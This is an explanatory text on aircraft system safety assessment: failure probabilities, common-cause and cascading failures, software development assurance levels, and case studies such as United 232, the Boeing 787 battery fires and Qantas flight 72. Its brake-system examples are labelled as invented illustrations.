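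Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* describes cascading effects analysis as one of the formal methods that the 2023 revision introduced. In its 2024 circular, the FAA lists it alongside the three common cause analyses. The FAA also tells companies to consider cascading effects when they look for common causes, so the methods overlap. Cascading failures become more likely as more aircraft functions share computers and data networks.

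Sometimes the first failure only makes the second more likely. If two generators share the load and one stops, the other has to work harder. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates multiply the usual result by a factor m, the increase in the surviving part's failure rate:

probability of losing both ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × m × t²

Suppose two failures each occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If they are independent, the probability that both occur in a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁸. If the first failure makes the second five times as likely, that probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the first always causes the second, engineers count the pair as a single failure instead of multiplying the two probabilities.

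### United Airlines flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 carrying 296 people broke apart at 37,000 feet, and debris from its fan disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the flight engineer saw hydraulic pressure and fluid quantity fall to zero. The crew switched on an auxiliary pump with its own power source, but it couldn't restore pressure because there was no fluid left to pump.

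The pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger helped them. They reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure and crashed on the runway. The official count of 111 deaths excludes a passenger who died 31 days later, whom the regulations classed as seriously injured.

The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, a later account of the accident and its lessons, reports that people had assumed the loss of any one hydraulic system would leave enough control to fly. Designers also considered the three systems well enough isolated to survive engine debris, but their pipes ran close together in the tail, where space was limited. The pilots could not move the control surfaces by hand because the forces were too great.

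The engine was supposed to be the other safeguard. An engine casing has to contain a broken blade, but it cannot practically contain a broken disk, so the disk must be strong enough that nobody expects one to fail in the life of the engine fleet. This disk had contained a metal defect since it was made in 1971. Inspectors examined the disk six times and never found the crack that grew from the defect, although the crack was about half an inch long by the last inspection.

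After the crash, the head of a private safety institute told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fear of Flying*, that design engineers expected the loss of all three systems "something like once every 300 years". However engineers reached that figure, multiplying the failure rates of the three systems would not have accounted for the possibility that one disk could cut the pipes of all three.

Earlier accidents had shown that a single failure could disable several hydraulic systems. In 1973, debris from a DC-10 engine damaged two of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems. In 1981, a failed fan on a Lockheed L-1011 disabled three of four. In 1985, a ruptured bulkhead on a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 destroyed all four, and the aircraft crashed.

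The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure to detect the crack, and added that the debris had exceeded the protection built into the hydraulics. Albright, in *Case Study United Airlines 232*, argues that this puts too much blame on maintenance and too little on the FAA's approach to certification. He has a point about the design, because a better inspection would have stopped this disk from breaking but would not have protected the hydraulics if another disk broke.

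When the FAA certified the DC-10, it required the manufacturer to minimise the damage from a burst engine rotor, but neither the agency nor the industry had guidance on how to do it. The FAA issued an advisory circular on the subject in 1988 and revised it after the crash, using what investigators had learned about how debris spreads. It also ordered changes to the DC-10's hydraulics to prevent a total loss of hydraulic power, and advised engine makers to allow for hidden metal defects when setting a rotor's service life.

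The FAA lists no changes to the aircraft or engine regulations themselves. Rotor bursts remain outside section 25.1309(b), so the ban on catastrophic single failures still does not apply to them. Instead, a company has to take precautions that minimise the hazard.

### Recognising a weak claim of independence

An assessor should doubt a claim of independence when the only evidence is a system diagram. A diagram of the DC-10's hydraulics would show three separate systems, but the assessor also needs to know where the pipes run, how far apart they are, and whether anyone has checked this since the last design change.

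Instruments and monitors need to be checked as carefully as the channels they monitor. In one incident in the course notes, all the generators on an aircraft shared one frequency meter, which was faulty. The crew switched off every generator because the electrical frequency appeared to be wrong.

A very small result is another warning sign. If each of three channels fails on one flight in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives a total loss on one flight in a trillion. That figure is right only if fewer than one channel failure in 100 million has a cause that disables all three. Few engineers could defend that claim, and it would be no easier to defend for three AI safeguards that share a weakness.

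Engineers have no failure rate for a pipe that someone routed through the wrong clamp, and shared failures in any one design are usually too rare to measure. They can use a value of β from other equipment, but they must argue that the equipment is similar enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long experience with such estimates, and it reports that it still often debates its treatment of common causes with plant operators' analysts.

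The three analyses therefore depend mostly on what the engineers think to look for. Saab's checklists draw on past incidents, so they catch known problems well but new ones less reliably. Johansson and colleagues add that the work takes a lot of time and that common mode findings sometimes conflict directly with cost-saving decisions.

Engineers can still calculate how much depends on a judgment. In the illustrative brake budget, each channel of the control unit may fail on one flight in 200, and the budget allows a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight that a shared cause disables both, which is a β of 0.1%. If the true value were 1%, the unit would fail about two and a half times as often as its limit allows. The engineers therefore have to argue that no more than one channel failure in 1,000 would also disable the other channel.

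## Verifying the finished design with failure data

During design, engineers set a maximum failure probability for each part. Once the hardware exists, they compare these limits with test results and service records in the system safety assessment (SSA).

### The procedure

1. Replace each budgeted failure rate with one supported by evidence, and record where it came from.
2. Update the fault trees to match the design as built, and recalculate them.
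3. Confirm every safety requirement, including those without a number. For example, someone has to check that two computers really do have separate power supplies.
4. Check every assumption, such as the length of the average flight, the independence of two failures, or the crew's response to a warning.
5. Combine the results for all the systems in an aircraft safety assessment.

The last step matters because each team's results depend on other teams' systems. For example, the brake engineers may have graded the loss of all wheel braking as hazardous because the thrust reversers could still slow the aircraft. Someone then has to check that nothing in the finished design can disable both the brakes and the reversers.

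The table below applies the first two steps to the illustrative brake budget. The evidence is invented too.

| Event | Budget per flight | Evidence per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of green hydraulic supply | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure of one control channel | 5 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Loss of the green circuit | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure of blue valves and linkages | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
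| Loss of the blue circuit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Loss of all wheel braking | 8 × 10⁻⁸, plus 2 × 10⁻⁸ in reserve | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The hydraulic supply and the blue valves both missed their targets, but the total is still below the limit of 10⁻⁷ because the engineers had kept a reserve. They would need to revise the two requirements and record why the new values are acceptable.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

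Many of the numbers in a fault tree come from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each part can fail, then work out what each failure would do to the system and the aircraft. They can do this for individual components, such as seals and resistors (a piece-part FMEA), or treat a whole unit or circuit as a block and ask how its output could go wrong (a functional FMEA).

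The FAA considers an exhaustive piece-part analysis impractical for modern equipment built from microcircuits, so engineers often use a functional analysis for such equipment. These three invented rows for the brakes show both types of analysis.

| Part or function | Failure mode | Rate per hour | Effect | How anyone finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator seal (piece-part) | Leaks | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | No pressure for emergency braking | Only at a maintenance check |
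| Accumulator check valve (piece-part) | Sticks open | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Pressure drains away when the blue pump stops, so there is no emergency braking | Only at a maintenance check |
| Control channel (functional) | Stops sending brake commands | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | The other channel takes over | A monitor alerts the crew |

Engineers then summarise the table by grouping failure modes that have the same effect and adding their rates. The failure modes in the first two rows both disable emergency braking without anyone noticing, so they become one basic event in the fault tree, "accumulator fails", with a combined rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The third row becomes a separate event, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ on a five-hour flight, the value in the previous table.

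A functional FMEA is less certain because engineers may not know how a unit's failures divide between different effects. A faulty channel could stop sending commands, or it could apply the brakes when nobody has pressed the pedals. As one remedy, the FAA suggests assuming that every failure of the unit causes the condition under study. The engineers would then use the channel's full failure rate in both the fault tree for lost braking and the fault tree for unwanted braking.

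### Where failure rates come from

Before any hardware exists, engineers can estimate failure rates from handbooks such as the US military's MIL-HDBK-217, which gives typical rates for types of electronic component and factors to adjust them for temperature and other stresses. The rates are for generic parts, so they may not fit a particular supplier's product or its location in the aircraft.

Suppliers can also test the actual part, but low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. If a test produces no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the total test hours. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, such as 100 units running continuously for about four months each. The result applies only to the conditions of the test.

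The FAA asks companies to base failure rates on the service history of the same or similar components in the same or similar environment, where it is available. The rate should cover all causes of failure, including the way the aircraft is operated. A company that uses a rate from another product has to show that the products are similar enough. Software has no comparable failure rate.

### Allowing for uncertainty

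For a hazardous condition such as the loss of all wheel braking, the FAA normally accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" the limit. It may accept a larger factor in some cases, because many features of an analysis can affect a very small calculated probability.

Even with this allowance, the FAA wants companies to identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods, and to handle uncertainty conservatively. If a company cannot validate data that a result depends on, it should make the analysis or design more conservative, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the data were wrong. A company that chose the most favourable rates and also relied on the factor of three would be using the same uncertainty twice in its own favour.

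To test a conclusion, engineers can change the inputs and recalculate. In the brake example, doubling any one probability raises the total to at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the allowance, but doubling all of them raises it to 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high. The design can therefore tolerate one bad estimate better than a mistake that affects every part, such as assuming that the landing gear bay is cooler than it is.

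### What an assessor should find in the file

The FAA lists what a typical analysis should include, to the extent necessary to show compliance:

- the system's functions, its boundaries and its interfaces with other systems
- the parts and equipment, with their specifications and any development assurance levels
- each failure condition, with its severity class and probability
- the basis for each severity class, such as an analysis or a flight test
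- the failure rates, where they came from, and why they apply to this aircraft
- the support for each assumption
- the precautions against common causes
- any actions the analysis requires from flight crews or ground crews, including maintenance checks.

The file should also let a reader trace each conclusion back through the work that led to it. An assessor can test this by choosing one probability near the top of a fault tree and following it down to a test record or a set of service data. If the trail ends at an unexplained number in a supplier's document, that number is an assumption the company needs to justify.

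### From exposure times to mandatory checks

Any calculation that includes a latent failure assumes that somebody will check for it. The brake budget allows the accumulator a failure probability of 1 in 100. At a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the accumulator reaches that probability after 2,000 hours, so it stays within the budget only if mechanics check it at least that often.

The rule on latent failures also requires the company to first try to eliminate the latency, because the probability of losing all wheel braking would be about ten times the limit if the accumulator had already failed. A pressure sensor with a cockpit warning might do this. If that isn't practical, the FAA prefers pilot checks or automatic tests, such as one at power-up, over maintenance at long intervals. Meeting the circular's limit of 1 in 1,000 for a latent failure would mean checking the accumulator every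 200 hours.

Some checks are part of basic servicing or are things a crew would reasonably do anyway. The company lists the others in the SSA as candidates for certification maintenance requirements. FAA circular AC 25-19A explains how to select the final requirements from these candidates. The selected requirements go into the airworthiness limitations section of the aircraft's maintenance instructions, which makes them mandatory. Because the calculated intervals are uncertain, the FAA permits small, controlled adjustments and exceptional short-term extensions.

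Mandatory tasks can also cover similar parts that wear out together. If their failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the company may have to set a replacement time for them.

### Learning from aircraft in service

SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) leaves the assessment of aircraft already in service to two other documents, ARP5150A for transport aircraft and ARP5151A for general aviation aircraft and rotorcraft. Broadly, a company decides what to monitor, assesses the risk when something unexpected happens, and chooses a response.

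The company can compare the SSA's predictions with service data. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies three million hours a year. At the predicted rate, about 15 accumulators would fail each year. If mechanics find 40 failures in a year, the prediction is almost certainly too low, and the company should shorten the check interval or change the part. If they find far fewer than 15, the company may be able to justify a longer interval. The FAA allows a company with a new type of system to start with cautious assumptions and relax them as it collects service data.

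### The Boeing 787 batteries

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. Cells in both batteries had vented, meaning they had overheated and released their contents.

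Boeing had predicted that cells would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). The entire fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed.

If the prediction had been right, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours would have been 0.0052. The probability of at least two would have been about half the square of that number, or 1 in 74,000. The prediction may have been for a single battery. Each aircraft had two, so in that case the probability would have been about 1 in 19,000. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is almost 50 times the predicted rate.

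The prediction came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar lithium-ion cells in industrial use. None had failed, so the company estimated a failure rate statistically. The amount of data may have been sufficient, since 14,000 cells in continuous use accumulate 30 million hours in about three months, enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a single cell. But the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells were used or the conditions they had to withstand. Industrial cells, for example, do not go through the altitude changes that aircraft cells do.

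Boeing also underestimated the effects of a single cell failure. It classed a battery fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous, and it identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent. In Boston, a short circuit in one cell set off thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature, which spread to the other seven cells.

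The assumption rested largely on a single test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells heated up but did not vent. But the battery was an early version without the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. The test also took place at the normal temperature of the equipment bay, about 10–15°C, although the battery was approved for use at up to 70°C.

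In later tests at 70°C, the NTSB and the testing company UL found that a nail through one cell set off all the others, even in an ungrounded battery. Japanese investigators tested two grounded batteries, one at 70°C and one at 30°C, and an ungrounded battery at 30°C. The failure spread to more cells in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one. These are very few trials, but they suggest that both temperature and grounding mattered.

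If Boeing had recognised that one short circuit could cause a fire, a low failure rate would not have been enough to justify the design, because by Boeing's own classification a single failure would have led to a catastrophic condition.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of an internal short circuit. Neither the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA nor the FAA's own engineers noticed the omission. The assessment assumed that the failure would stay in one cell but did not state this, so reviewers had no explicit claim to challenge. The battery's specification also had no requirement covering a cell in thermal runaway, which made the missing test harder to notice. Yet the FAA's special conditions for the 787 batteries required the design to prevent uncontrolled temperature rises. The draft circular Boeing was using also advised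 extra caution when a company could not fully justify a critical assumption.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA train its engineers to check that companies identify and justify their assumptions and can trace each special condition to the evidence for it. It also asked Boeing to change how it assesses new technology.

Investigators never established what started the short circuit. The NTSB found that the manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and stray particles in the cells, but it could not show that either had caused this failure. Without a known cause to remove, Boeing changed the battery to make short circuits less likely, added insulation between the cells, and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft. In April 2013, the FAA required these changes before the grounded American 787s could fly again.

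## Software and design errors, which are given no failure rate

A hydraulic seal wears out at an unpredictable time, and two seals seldom wear out on the same flight. A software error, by contrast, is in every copy of the program from the first flight, and each copy goes wrong whenever it receives the input that triggers the error.

Ordinary redundancy gives little protection against a software or design error. If both channels of the brake control unit run the same program on the same sensor readings, an input that makes one channel fail makes the other fail at the same time. In the beta-factor model, β for such an error is close to 1, while the illustrative brake budget allowed 0.001.

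Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an equally complicated function built entirely from hardware could be just as hard to check as software. They also explain why safety margins help less with programs than with metal parts. A bracket made twice as strong as it needs to be will hold a slightly heavier load, but a program that gives the right answer for one input can give a wildly wrong one for a very similar input.

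### Whether a program can have a failure rate

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the observation that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. In flight, however, its inputs vary unpredictably, so its wrong answers arrive unpredictably too. If each input has a probability p of producing a wrong answer, and the program receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one wrong answer in t hours is:

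1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the formula for a part with a constant failure rate, with Kp in place of λ. If a flight control program reads 10 inputs per second, p would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the probability of a wrong answer on a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that p is seldom constant, because most programs store information from one run to the next. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that cannot go above 65,535, so it works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020.

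The standards also disagree. DO-178C, the software standard published by the American body RTCA, states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, but the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing. The dispute changes little for the rates that matter in this process. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that p might vary, and note that engineers would then need even more testing because they would have to estimate p separately for each point in the flight.

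### How long a test would have to run

If a program does have a constant failure rate λ, engineers can use the same rule as for hardware tests, three divided by the hours without a failure. The rule comes from making the test so long that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

With λ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives the same figure for the standard's strictest level, and 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

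Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years, if the engineers could supply all of them with realistic inputs. But many short runs are a poor substitute for a long one, since a million copies that each run for an hour would miss any failure that occurs only after the first hour. If a copy fails and the programmers correct the mistake, the test has to start again, because they now have a different program. Flying the aircraft doesn't provide enough hours either. Even if a fleet flew 60 million hours over its whole life without a failure, that would support only a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the limit.

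Another approach is to measure how fast a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight control requirement after 23 corrections, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

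Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures are fixed first, and each remaining bug is harder to find and has less effect on reliability.

They also modeled how confident someone with no prior opinion of a program should be after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 1 in 2 chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. Claiming a higher probability requires good reasons for confidence in the program from before the test began.

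A company might find those reasons in its record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, the same statistical approach gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes, the probability is about 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product does not meet the requirement. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the company knows the first ten products met the requirement and that the eleventh is the same kind of product.

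### Development assurance

The aviation process avoids the problem by not requiring a failure rate for software. As Littlewood and Strigini note, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour excludes software faults, so mistakes in a program add nothing to the calculated probability of failure.

The company has to show that it looked for software and design errors thoroughly enough, rather than estimate a failure rate for them. The FAA calls this development assurance, and defines it as all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that the company has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA reasons that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but may be unable to list all the possible states of a complex one, let alone test them.

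Engineers use the severity class from the functional hazard assessment to assign a development assurance level, from A to E, which determines how thorough the work must be. They can do this even when they cannot predict how the software might fail internally. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but its failures result in false alerts, misleading information or loss of the warning, and engineers can grade the severity of each.

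The last three columns below show what DO-178C demands of software at each level.

| Worst failure condition | Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
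| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

### Levels for functions and levels for items

ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the development guide, distinguishes the level of a function from the level of an item. A function is something the aircraft does, such as braking, and its level determines how carefully engineers write and check its requirements. An item is a piece of software or electronic hardware that carries out part of the function, and its level determines how carefully programmers follow DO-178C or circuit designers follow DO-254.

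A company can sometimes develop parts of a design to lower levels. If a catastrophe would require separate errors in independent parts, ARP4754A offers two options. The company can develop one part to level A and the others to the level their own effects require, but no lower than C. Or it can develop two parts to level B and any others to no lower than C. The function as a whole stays at level A, so the work on the overall requirements and on the claim that the parts are independent must still meet level A.

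To be independent, the parts need different requirements, so that one wrong requirement does not cause errors in both. They also need to be developed separately, so that the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake when implementing the requirements.

On the S18, unwanted braking of all wheels after V1 is catastrophic. Suppose, as an invented example, that one function computes the braking commands and a separate monitor shuts off the green hydraulic pressure if it detects a command when nobody has pressed the pedals. The catastrophe then requires one error in the control function and another in the monitor.

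1. The engineers give the braking function as a whole level A.
2. They ask what an error in the monitor could do by itself. It could shut off the green circuit for no reason, and the blue circuit would take over. They grade that as major, which calls for level C.
3. Under the first option, the control function gets level A and the monitor gets level C. Under the second, both get level B.
4. The software and electronics for each function take that function's level.
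5. The engineers look for anything the two functions share. If both run on the same type of processor, one mistake in the processor's design could defeat them together, so the processor needs level A under either option.
6. They repeat the exercise for every other failure condition the parts contribute to, such as the loss of all wheel braking, and keep the strictest result for each part.

A company might also reverse the first option, giving level A to the monitor, the simpler program, and a lower level to the control function, if the control function's other failure conditions permit it.

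### What the levels mean for programmers

A company must show that it has met the objectives in DO-178C, but it chooses how. Many of the objectives concern tracing. Each requirement must be traceable to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each line of code must be traceable to a requirement. A program trained from examples cannot be traced in the same way.

An independent check is done by someone who did not write the work being checked. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks on 12 more objectives than level B does. The two extra objectives are the strictest form of test coverage and a check on any machine code that cannot be traced to the source code.

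Coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code ran. Suppose the automatic brakes should come on if the crew have armed them and *either* main landing gear is on the ground, but a programmer writes *both* by mistake.

| Armed | Left gear on ground | Right gear on ground | What the requirement calls for | What the program does |
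|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake | Brake |
| No | No | No | Do not brake | Do not brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake | Do not brake |

The program passes the first two tests, which are enough for level B because the decision has come out both ways. At level A, engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage. Showing this for the left gear requires the third test, which exposes the mistake. A decision with three conditions needs at least four such tests, while testing every possible combination takes eight. With ten conditions, the numbers are 11 and 1,024.

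If the requirement itself had called for both wheels, the program would have passed every test, much as the software did on an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993.

### What connects a level with safety

This scheme does not convert levels into probabilities. Level A means that the company did more work and more people checked it. It seems reasonable to expect fewer mistakes as a result, but this needs evidence.

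Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software that was developed to DO-178B, the previous edition, and failed to carry out its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly about 80 million hours a year, or about 2.4 billion hours in 30 years at that rate. The zero-failure formula would then put the rate of such losses below roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software on an average aircraft.

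That is an impressive result, and probably the best argument for the process. But the calculation overstates it, because the fleet used to be smaller and many older aircraft carried little or no software of this kind. The record also counts only destroyed aircraft, not injuries or near misses, and it excludes software that correctly implemented a dangerous requirement, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Since the record contains no losses at any software level, nobody can use it to show that level A software is safer than level B, or by how much.

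The record also covers many programs taken together, and a new program has no record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic about successful methods is an objection to the belief that a new program will be as good as its predecessors. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, they judged that the aviation approach "falls far short of providing the assurance needed". Daniels and Tudor reply that experience since 1993 has made the position more satisfactory than that.

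Some companies want regulators to accept ready-made software based on its service history alone. That history counts only if it comes from the same version of the software, on the same hardware, in the same kind of use, and if faults were reliably recorded. The usual cautionary example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed because it reused software that had worked on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5's different flight path.

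Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program before it runs. They describe a 2018 trial on car software in which human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48 errors that testers had planted. The tool based on formal methods, which Tudor's company makes, was 60–80% faster and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Since every method found all the planted errors, the trial measured speed more than safety. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that a proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft.

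### Programs written by separate teams

To keep identical programs from failing together, a company could have several teams write the program separately and use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million inputs, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. The lower levels that ARP4754A allows for independent parts also depend on separate teams making different mistakes.

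John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

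The versions were individually reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If versions with that average failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail on the same input at most about 170 times. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

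One explanation is that teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder to handle than others, an explanation that applies even if the teams have nothing in common. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

Critics attacked the experiment's methods, and in 1990 Knight and Leveson replied that the claimed benefits of writing separate versions would remain hypotheses until controlled experiments supported them. In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton used their data to argue in favor of the practice. He calculated that a vote among three of the versions would have failed 5 to 9 times less often than a single version, compared with nearly 500 times less often if the errors had been independent. Hatton thought this smaller gain was still worth having where failure is expensive,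 but other researchers answered that nobody could rely on it without measuring how often the versions fail together. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, note that the benefits remain controversial even though some industries have widely adopted the practice.

Both sides were arguing about programs that fail fairly often, and experiments can hardly use any other kind. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that the versions were independent, and calculate a system failure rate several hundred times too low. Experiments therefore cannot establish that versions of the programs that fly an airliner fail independently, although they can refute independence.

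Regulators have not settled the matter either. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA told a meeting, which one of them attended, that it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against an error that could disable all the flight controls. They trace this position to a draft that EASA never formally issued. The FAA disagreed, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to reach agreement. Given Hatton's numbers, a middle course seems reasonable, in which a company uses different software for the most critical functions but takes no credit for multiplying probabilities. The level rules already partly follow this approach, since even a part with an independent partner may not be assigned a level below C when the outcome would be catastrophic.

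### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when it suddenly pitched nose-down. It did so again less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. Many passengers were not wearing seat belts. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

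The A330 has three units that measure its speed, altitude and attitude and pass on its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit had begun to send brief bursts of false data. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one measurement as another. Some of the false values showed a very high angle of attack, as if the aircraft were about to stall.

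The flight control computers were designed to handle this by comparing the values from the three units. When one value stood out, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike and for almost every pattern of spikes. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers treated it as valid. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

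One faulty unit was enough to cause the problem, although the aircraft had three so that it could tolerate the failure of one. Having several primary flight control computers did not help, because they all used the same algorithm. Separate teams of programmers would not have helped either if they had worked from the same description of the algorithm. More thorough code coverage would probably also have missed the problem, because the code did what its designers intended.

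The ATSB called this a design limitation. It found that Airbus's safety assessment and other development work on the software in the early 1990s had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. The SAE guides did not yet exist, so the accident is evidence about the general approach rather than the guides' wording. But their method would also have depended on an engineer thinking of that pattern of spikes.

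The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the limitation had made an aircraft pitch down. That is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit for a hazardous condition but some 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Nobody could have calculated this rate beforehand. The unit's false data had appeared only three known times in 128 million hours of operation, and the spikes also had to occur at particular times to cause a pitch-down.

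Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the manufacturer of the measuring unit improved the unit's ability to detect such faults. The investigators never found out what triggered the false data.

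## Hazards that arise without a failed component

The dive of Qantas flight 72 began with a faulty measuring unit, but other accidents happen when every part works as specified and the combination is still dangerous. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues that engineers who search for failures will overlook these accidents.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a landing on a very wet runway. Because thrust reversers are dangerous if they open in flight, the aircraft's software blocked them until it received signs of a touchdown, such as weight on the wheels and a high enough wheel speed. The wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not receive these signs, so it kept the reversers blocked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The A320 overrun at Warsaw was this kind of accident.

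Another of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. In Leveson's account, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

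Leveson blames the conventional practice of studying each part of a system separately and then combining the results. This works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops, and engineers can examine interactions two at a time. She accepts that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but thinks software has made them false for many newer ones.

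The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. In the FAA's terms, the software that blocked the reversers did not fail, but its requirements contained an error. The SAE process deals with errors through development assurance, so its ability to prevent such cases depends on whether careful development finds wrong requirements.

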